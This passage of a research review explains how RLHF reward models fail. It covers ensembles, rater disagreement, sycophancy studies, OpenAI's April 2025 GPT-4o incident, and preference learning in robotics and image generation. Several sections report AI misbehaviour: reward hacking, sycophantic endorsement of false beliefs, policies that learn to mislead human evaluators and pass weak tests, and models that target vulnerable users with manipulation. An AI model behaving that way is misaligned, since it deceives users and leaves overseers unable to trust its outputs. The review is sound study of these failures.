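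The individual reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about the answers that optimisation favoured. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best. On summarisation with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by the average single model beat the starting policy's 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3 percent, and one whose members differed in pretraining reached 90 percent. The second ensemble removed about a third of the single model's losses but required five pretraining runs.

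A larger reward model, trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, judged these comparisons. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a general language model as the judge instead, ensembles still did better than single models, but more of the RL runs showed overoptimisation. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward model can miss errors that the two share.

Shared errors also limit the ensembles. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid getting them wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so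 combining their scores didn't prevent them.

If five reward models have independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores reduces the typical error by a factor of √5, to about 45 percent of its original size. Averaging does not reduce an error common to all five. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies: as an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the models' shared bias.

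### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

Another approach is to find the reward model's mistakes and train on them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents a method for this called REFORM. One policy, trained on human preferences, writes answers that should be good. At each step, REFORM favours those of the policy's five most probable tokens that lower the reward model's score. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, writes answers that should be bad, and REFORM steers it toward high scores. Answers that the reward model ranks in the wrong order become new training pairs.

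REFORM added about 10 percent more pairs to two safety data sets. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.28 to 62.69 percent on one and from 68.75 to 67.01 percent on the other, but with only 512 test pairs in each set, these drops could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang then altered the test answers by padding them, or by repeating, misspelling or capitalising harmful words. On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy than the originals, but not when the harmful words were capitalised.

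The method depends on correctly identifying which answers are good. One answer it treated as good refused to help with a cyberattack but was full of misspellings and stray capitals, so a low score for it isn't clearly a mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the new pairs. They also say that the search can't cover every possible failure, so the resulting reward model has fewer known weaknesses but may still have others.

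Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model computes its score from thousands of features, any of which might be a superficial cue such as length. Their model, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a weighted sum of factors that can't be negative:

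r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … ,

where θ measures how strongly each factor is present in an answer and φ is the factor's weight for all answers. The model learns a probability distribution for each θ and φ, so it can represent uncertainty. Training also pushes most of them toward zero, so that each score depends on only a few factors. Duan and colleagues report less overoptimisation than with strong existing methods and better results on unfamiliar data. But if length predicts people's choices well throughout the training data, it could still survive as one of the few factors.

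### Fresh labels

Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback, and found that this improved both their data and their models. Unlike the remedies above, this approach gives the reward model new information from people about the policy's current outputs.

The RL formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If a developer splits a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, every round covers d/k, and the gains add up to

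d(α − β log d + β log k).

The new labels therefore add β · d · log k to the gain. When α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 8, the gain is 3.8 with one round and 6.6 with four.

Gao and colleagues derived this estimate but didn't test it. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the benefit per round shrinks, but the total gain still grows without limit, so the estimate can't hold for very large k. If it is roughly right, it partly answers Karpathy's objection to such corrections, because the policy still finds new errors in every round but can improve further before they outweigh the gains.

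### Whether benchmarks predict the trained policy

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so developers would like a quicker way to choose a reward model. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used test in which the reward model scores a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, with prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) later reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

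Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used new prompts from people in *RewardBench 2* and designed it to be harder than the original RewardBench. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it, partly because of its format. Most of the 1,865 cases have one good answer and three bad ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). A model that ranked the good answer above each bad one 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would pick the best of the four only 73 percent of the time. Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new benchmark correlate highly with performance in later use.

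A high correlation across many reward models doesn't identify the best one for a particular policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between policies and was not always the most accurate. The one that scored 65.4 had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest increase in true reward. A benchmark can therefore help a developer reject weak reward models, but choosing among the good ones still takes trial runs with the particular policy.

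## Whether people can judge what the model produces

A reward model is trained and tested on people's choices, so its test score can't reveal mistakes those people share. Raters often disagree about which answer is better, and many trust a confident tone or miss an error that takes effort to find. If training favors answers that benefit from these weaknesses, ratings will rise whether or not the answers improve.

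### How often raters agree

The labelers Ouyang and colleagues hired for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 percent. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65 percent on the hardest comparisons to about 80 percent on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two samples from the same policy, and these on-policy comparisons also help training most.

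Later projects report similar rates of agreement. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70 percent of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86 percent on which was less harmful. In *HREF* (2024), which tests how well models follow instructions, agreement averaged 67 percent and ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across 11 kinds of task, even though annotators spent about three minutes on each comparison. Ziegler and colleagues report 38 percent for sentiment and 46 percent for summaries, but their labelers chose among four texts, so guessing would give 25 percent.

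Disagreement among raters limits a reward model's measured accuracy, because the test labels come from the same kind of people. Suppose a share m of raters prefers the more popular answer on every pair. Two raters then agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², which equals 72.6 percent when m is about 0.84. A reward model that always picked the popular answer would match 84 percent of individual labels. But raters would also agree 72.6 percent of the time if they were unanimous on 45 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and then no reward model could exceed 72.6 percent. InstructGPT's reward models scored 72.4 percent, and the agreement rate alone can't determine whether that was close to the best possible score or more than 11 points below it.

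Asking several people about each pair helps to distinguish random mistakes from real differences of opinion, since a majority vote removes random mistakes but can't settle an even split. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three labels, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent. If all pairs were equally hard, the same calculation would predict about 78 percent, so much of the disagreement was probably noise. Collecting three labels per pair triples the cost of labeling. Dropping the least consistent labelers did not help. Researchers who discussed comparisons with each other agreed about 95 percent of the time, though discussion can spread mistakes as well as correct them.

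### Confidence, length and style

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts and another group to check the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Making factual errors or misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less.

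In a second experiment, they used hidden instructions to change the tone of the models' answers, and checked 300 of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone of the answer | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

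The authoritative answers had the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them, even though they had been told to look facts up. The difference is large, though the researchers checked only a few answers in each tone and their own ratings may be somewhat biased. Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its quality rating. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, because good answers may sound more assertive. Raters also preferred longer answers, until they became repetitive.

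To separate such features from quality, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. People judged 100 pairs for each feature. They were about evenly split on flattery, while commercial chatbots acting as judges chose the flattering version 75 to 85 percent of the time. Reward models' choices were close to people's on flattery but differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness.

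These reward models seem to have amplified small imbalances in their training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time, and when only one used a list, it was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on additional pairs in which the exaggerated version lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

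People's preference for formatting may also depend on the material. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators chose the answer with headings, bullets and bold type in 57 percent of their 60 verdicts. With so few verdicts, that result can't be distinguished from an even split. A third volunteer chose the first response all 30 times.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examines whether human comparisons encourage it. Sharma and colleagues labelled answers in Anthropic's public helpfulness data with features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used logistic regression to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors, though people also preferred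 truthful answers, other things being equal. In further tests, people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

However, agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines this data set and two others with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Human comparisons therefore seem to favor agreement somewhat, to a degree that varies with the subject and how the labels were collected.

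Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RL would strengthen such a tendency. Suppose a user states a false belief, and divide the reference model's possible answers into those that endorse it and those that correct it. Since the optimal policy reweights each answer by exp(r/β), training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by

(average of exp(r/β) over endorsements) / (average of exp(r/β) over corrections).

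Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can decide the result. Suppose the reference model endorses a user's mistaken belief 20 percent of the time and corrects it otherwise. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten endorsements score 0, and the rest are charming enough to score 3, so endorsements average 0.3. With β at 5, which allows little optimisation, endorsements fall to 18 percent of responses. With β at 0.5, they rise to 58 percent. A developer who tested the model early in training could therefore conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

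Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, the reward models scored 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on about 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling chose more sycophantic answers as n grew, and on the rest it chose less sycophantic ones. The same reward can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority. The researchers told a model whether to endorse or correct the user, so answers it wrote without that instruction might score differently.

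Their proposed remedy lowers the reward for endorsing a false belief by just enough to keep such endorsements from becoming more common than in the reference model. They prove that this changes the usual RLHF policy as little as possible, but they have not trained a policy with it. The remedy also requires a program that can detect these endorsements, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's errors.

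### Does RLHF cause sycophancy or amplify it?

Several studies from 2026 examine when in training sycophancy appears. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high on sycophancy as they would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

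Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3, one of the same families. After the models answered questions correctly, the user objected. The share of answers that changed from right to wrong rose from 12 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 32 percent after DPO. On the closest test used by Yang and colleagues, the rise was only from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. That test applied four increasingly forceful rebuttals, which may have left less room for an increase.

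The increase in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found did not come from human preferences. In about half of OLMo 3's comparisons, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. After training on only these pairs, the model gave in 35 percent of the time. When the preferred and rejected answers were swapped, this fell to 0.6 percent. Yet the researchers found no examples of the behaviour in the data, and only 4 percent of the data consisted of conversations with more than one turn. In a follow-up, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), removing 30,000 of the most suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

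The results also depend on what researchers count as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). Every model that had only been pretrained already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained-only models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly.

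This tendency to give in was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in one model family and increased it in another. Yao and colleagues warn against measuring it only by how often answers change. Later training made models more certain, so a suggestion in the prompt changed fewer answers even when it moved the probabilities just as much.

Most of this evidence is about DPO and similar methods, often with comparisons that AI models generated or judged, so it doesn't directly test RL on a reward learned from people. In an earlier study cited by Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. But Shapira and colleagues found that a model was more sycophantic after PPO than at its supervised starting point. RLHF can amplify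 sycophancy, but it doesn't appear to be the only source, or always the main one. Developers often use answers written by other chatbots for supervised training, which can pass on sycophancy from those chatbots' preference training.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Unlike sycophantic answers, which exploit what a rater likes, misleading answers exploit what the rater can't check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training unintentionally produces misleading answers.

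In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general chatbot comparisons. In the other task, a model wrote programs. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests. This imitated their evaluators, who had typically written two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

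People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They received more money for correct judgements. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. People also accepted far more wrong answers:

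| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RL | Wrong answers accepted after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward, people judged the trained model's answers wrongly 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing between two options. They were at least as careful with the trained models, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

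The trained model invented more plausible evidence, quoted selectively and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than RL itself. The models were small, the time limits were short, and the programming result comes from training on a reward that only imitated human judgement. Still, the study shows that a policy can learn to fool both the reward model and people. If it does, new labels from the same people may not correct it.

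### Users who are easily swayed

Developers can also train models on ratings from a product's users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by RL on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded this with good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

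A policy can do this because its answer depends on the conversation. If a user reveals that flattery works, flattering that user earns reward without reducing the reward from other conversations. Such behaviour is also hard to detect. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable and a developer reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 36 percent chance that none involves a vulnerable user. The users in these experiments were simulated and the researchers designed their weaknesses, so the results show that RL can find such a strategy, but not how often real users would reward it.

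### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

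The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

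Before release, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user data than to the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a release even when user data looked good, and to consider adding an earlier trial with volunteers.

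This case shows that a sycophantic model can pass a large company's checks and reach the public. It also shows that user approval is a poor check on a model trained for user approval, since the check and the training favour the same agreeable answers. It doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because several things changed at once and the company published no comparison without the ratings. The case also isn't clear evidence against paid comparisons, because users were rating replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues expect more bias towards agreement in that situation, though they haven't tested this. The company also says that another part of the reward had been holding sycophancy back.

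### Loss of variety

A model can give nearly the same answer to everyone without any answer being false or flattering, and people who judge answers one pair at a time can't detect this. Jiang and colleagues studied the problem in *Artificial Hivemind*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, using 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies also wrote very similar answers.

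Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and AI judges matched people's ratings less well when individual tastes differed, even among answers of similar overall quality. Training a policy to maximise such a reward does little to preserve answers that only some people love. But the similarity between models doesn't by itself show that RLHF is the cause, because companies also train their models on much of the same web text and on the outputs of one another's models.

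### Better raters and help for raters

More skilled and careful raters would catch some of these errors. In the experiment on tone, the researchers marked factual errors in almost five times as many ordinary answers as the crowdworkers did. But removing raters' time limits may not be enough. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the reward model for arguments was trained on labels from people with no time limit, and the policy trained on it still raised the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points. The researchers didn't vary how much time these evaluators had, so they can't say how many of the errors the evaluators would have caught with more time.

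AI-written critiques can point raters to possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who saw such critiques found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reports that for code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred a model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. The model sometimes invented bugs, but people working with it reported fewer false bugs than the model alone and caught about as many real ones.

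Help of this kind can also replace a rater's judgement with the machine's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. A critique may be safer than a suggested label because a rater can check its reasons, but a persuasive and mistaken critique could sway raters in the same way.

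Another approach accepts that the supervisor will be weaker than the model and asks how much a strong model can learn from poor labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small models in place of human supervisors and measured

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor),

where each term is a score on the task. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70, and the same student trained on correct labels 80, the student has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 came close to the performance of GPT-3.5, with an extra loss term that let it trust its own confident answers over the labels. On predicting human preferences between chatbot answers, which is the task of a reward model, ordinary training recovered only about a tenth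 of the gap. The small models' mistakes may also be easier to see past than people's, because a strong model that has read a great deal of human writing may find human errors easy to imitate.

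## Human preferences in robotics, control and image generation

A robot policy often starts from random movement, whereas a chatbot can already write before RLHF begins. Raters watch short clips of the robot's behavior but can reread a chatbot's answer before judging it. Image generators are closer to chatbots because they are pretrained, but they also build each output over many steps.

### What changes when the policy controls a body

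A chatbot's reward model can give one score to a finished answer, but a robot's has to score every step, even though people compare only whole clips. When a person chooses between two 64-step clips, the choice provides at most one bit of information about 128 step rewards, and even 1,400 choices provide at most 175 bytes.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, argue for using ratings instead of comparisons. A person comparing two bad clips can only call them equal, but a person giving ratings can record that both are bad and has to watch only one clip per rating. With simulated feedback and equal numbers of labels, their method reached higher final returns than three comparison-based methods on four of six robot tasks. Their test with eight people compared it only with an older rating method, so it doesn't show that ratings from people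 work better than comparisons from people.

Judging a clip by its total reward also gives every step equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, suspected that people often choose between clips based on a few striking moments. Their reward model takes earlier steps into account and learns how much weight to give each step. On four maze tasks with real human labels, agents trained on it scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for the usual reward model and 59 for the true reward.

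Comparisons suit recorded behaviour better than live training, in which a person reacts as the agent moves. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a compromise in which people score the agent in real time and a program turns the scores into comparisons. The program compares scores given close together, because a person's standards drift over a session.

### How PEBBLE saved labels

Early in training, a robot with a random policy shows its rater little worth comparing. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the agent explore before anyone judged it. During this phase, its reward for reaching a state was

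log(distance from that state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far).

The agent received more reward for reaching states unlike those it had already seen, so it learned varied movements without any labels. A person could then choose between clips that differed meaningfully.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Its off-policy RL algorithm learns from stored steps that earlier policies took, so it needs less new behaviour. But each stored reward comes from the reward model in use at the time, so the rewards become inconsistent as the model changes. PEBBLE therefore recalculates every stored reward after each update to the reward model. On a four-legged walking task, this relabelling greatly improved performance, and the exploration phase improved it further.

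With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched RL with the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. A version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues did worse than its own true-reward baseline even with 2,100 comparisons. A program supplied all these comparisons. In separate tests, the PEBBLE researchers gave the feedback themselves and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. The 2017 team had used 900 for a backflip, but neither team measured the quality of the backflips.

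### Teachers that know the true reward

PEBBLE's comparisons came from a program called a scripted teacher. Like the program in the 2017 experiments, it always picks the clip with the higher true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based RL, explains that scripted teachers are attractive because they answer immediately and because the true reward measures the agent's success exactly.

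As in the gold-model experiment, the labels and the grades come from the same source, so such a test shows whether an algorithm can recover a known reward, not whether it can learn what people want. In PEBBLE's human experiments, for example, a simulated walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. A scripted teacher using that reward would not have penalized this gait. The researchers taught the robot to use both legs with 200 human comparisons.

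B-Pref makes its teachers imperfect in several ways. One reverses 10 percent of its answers, another chooses at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and a short-sighted one multiplies the weight of each step by 0.9 for every step that follows it. A movement 22 steps before the end of a clip counts about a tenth as much as the last one. PEBBLE and the older method performed fairly well when labels were correct but often poorly when some were wrong. These teachers' answers are still based on the true reward, so their mistakes never come from having a different idea of the task.

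Such tests make up much of the evidence. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based RL from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves. The practice continues in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), which adapts B-Pref's scripted errors to test robustness. Even a test with people may not be independent of the reward. In one *Residual Reward Models* (2025) experiment, five volunteers chose between clips of a robot opening a window while the screen displayed each clip's total reward as a guide.

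Methods sometimes perform better with human labels than with scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues found this on one robot task in 2017, and *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one existing method did much worse with scripted labels. Algorithms may therefore rank differently when people provide the labels. Large gains in tests with scripted labels are still useful evidence about how efficiently an algorithm uses clean labels.

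Most studies with people are small. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed 20 studies in which robots learned from real participants. They cite ten with fewer than 25 participants and five larger ones whose participants did not represent the intended users. In their own virtual-reality experiment, people gave feedback on how a robot moved around them. Feedback that people volunteered was a better indicator of how safe they felt than feedback the system requested. An experiment with a scripted teacher could not have shown this, because a scripted teacher does not feel safe or unsafe.

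### Spreading ten labels over thousands of clips

When labels are scarce but recordings are plentiful, a program can estimate the missing labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a video foundation model pretrained on a large collection of videos of people's everyday activities. The model turns each clip into a list of numbers, and clips of similar movements get similar lists.

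Optimal transport then matches labelled clips to unlabelled ones. Every clip on each side gets an equal share of a total mass of 1, and the program moves the mass from one side to the other at the lowest total cost, where cost is the distance between clips. Suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and the program wants a label for clips C and D. Write μ(A, C) for the mass that moves from A to C. With only these four clips, the score for preferring C to D is

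4 · (μ(A, C) · μ(B, D) − μ(A, D) · μ(B, C)).

If A sends all its mass to C and B sends all its mass to D, both amounts are 0.5 and the score is 1. If each sends 0.4 to its closer match and 0.1 to the other, the score is 0.6. When there are more labelled pairs, the program adds up their contributions to the score. It discards pairs whose scores are close to zero and trains an ordinary reward model on the rest.

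Luu and colleagues started with 10 labelled pairs, mostly from scripted teachers, and added 10,000 unlabelled pairs for walking and hopping tasks or 50,000 for robot-arm tasks. The policy learned only from recorded behaviour. These are averages over four data sets of each kind:

| Reward used to train the policy | Walking and hopping, score | Robot arm, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |
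| Learned from labels for all pairs | 92.4 | 80.1% |
| Learned from 10 labels, spread by the method | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| Learned from 10 labels alone | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| Zero at every step | 50.4 | 51.4% |

The last row shows how much the recordings contribute. With zero reward, the RL algorithm roughly imitates its data. On the arm tasks, this worked better than using a reward learned from 10 labels alone, so a bad reward can be worse than none. On one walking data set, the algorithm scored 100.7 with zero reward and 109.9 with the true reward, so a high score there is weak evidence that a learned reward is good. The method's gains on the other tasks are much better evidence.

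Luu and colleagues checked the guessed labels on seven data sets. The labels were right 90 to 99 percent of the time on six of them, but only 67 percent of the time on the seventh, where the arm had to sweep a puck into a hole. When people supplied the original 10 labels, the average score over seven data sets was 75.5, compared with 78.6 for scripted labels. Scripted labels had failed on one hopping data set even when there were many of them, so the researchers also used human labels for that data set in their main experiment.

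They also tested the method on a real robot arm. With five human labels, the arm lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 when the reward was learned from the labels alone. With 10 labels, it opened a drawer in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 5. Ten attempts are too few to establish differences of this size. The method also needs recordings that already contain some good behaviour. The researchers collected several dozen by operating the arm themselves, so the method took more human work than the labelling alone.

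### Letting a language model write the reward

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) developed In-Context Preference Learning (*ICPL*), which uses a language model in place of a neural reward model trained from scratch. They presented it at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026. The language model has already learned roughly what walking or jumping involves. Given a description of the task and the simulator's code, it writes six reward functions as short programs. RL trains an agent on each, and a person watches the six resulting videos and picks the best and the worst. The language model receives these choices, along with records of the rewards during training, and writes six new functions. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

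ICPL takes 49 comparisons. Each of its five rounds takes five comparisons to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the other five, and the final choice takes four more. With a scripted teacher, ICPL beat PEBBLE on seven of nine simulated tasks, even when PEBBLE had 15,000 comparisons, and tied on the two easiest. It scored 12.0 to PEBBLE's 8.5 on a four-legged running task, and 13.2 to 0.2 on a robot-hand task. The figures are the best of five runs for each method.

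Most of this advantage came from the language model's prior knowledge. When it wrote 30 reward functions without feedback, the best still beat PEBBLE on the same seven tasks, scoring 9.4 for running and 9.5 for the hand. Preferences from a scripted teacher raised these scores to 12.0 and 13.2. With real volunteers, the scores were 11.1 and 10.7, so people achieved about two thirds of the scripted teacher's improvement on running and one third on the hand. These fractions are rough because results varied widely between runs and only five volunteers took part in these tests.

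Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows changing commands, because people couldn't tell from the video whether it had obeyed. Their most convincing use of preferences was in making a simulated humanoid jump like a person, a task with no available reward. Many agents got off the ground by lifting one leg and pushing with the other. In the first round, a volunteer instead picked an agent that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. A reward based on height alone would have ruled out that agent. Later agents learned to bend both legs and jump, and 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred the result to the best jump produced without feedback. The main drawback is time, since every round trains new agents and takes several hours.

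### Robot models that are already pretrained

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Because it is pretrained, it can attempt a task before it gets any human feedback, much as a language model can. Researchers have started adapting preference methods from language models to these systems, often without a separate reward model.

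*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies two obstacles to applying preference optimization to robots. First, physical interactions can be irreversible, so a robot that has knocked over a glass can't easily try again from the same position, whereas a chatbot can answer the same prompt twice. Second, some robot models represent movements as tokens, and two different tokens can move an arm almost identically, so a change in their probabilities may be a poor measure of the change in behaviour. The method adjusts the weight of training examples to reduce both problems.

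*VISTA* (2026) uses preference optimisation for a narrower purpose, to make a model's actions depend more closely on what its camera shows. The preferences in such work need not come from people. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) notes that robotics researchers also take them from teacher models, cost functions, or the order of frames in a video, assuming that later frames show more progress. These labels are easy to collect, but success with them is not evidence that robots can learn from people.

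### Image and video generators

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat this process as an episode. The state is the prompt and the partly cleaned image, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only when the image is finished. Each step draws from a normal distribution around the model's prediction m, so its log-probability is easy to compute:

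log p(next image) = −‖next image − m‖² / (2s²) + constant,

where s is the amount of noise in that step. RL can then make the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable, as it does with tokens. There is also a more direct route that text does not allow. Pixels vary continuously, so a developer can differentiate the reward model's score with respect to the image and pass the gradient back through the generator.

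DPO has to be adapted for diffusion models because summing the probabilities of all the denoising paths that lead to an image is infeasible. In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023) use denoising errors instead. They add noise to both images in a human comparison and train the model to reduce its denoising error, relative to the reference model's, more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. They used 851,000 comparisons, and people preferred the tuned model's images to the original's.

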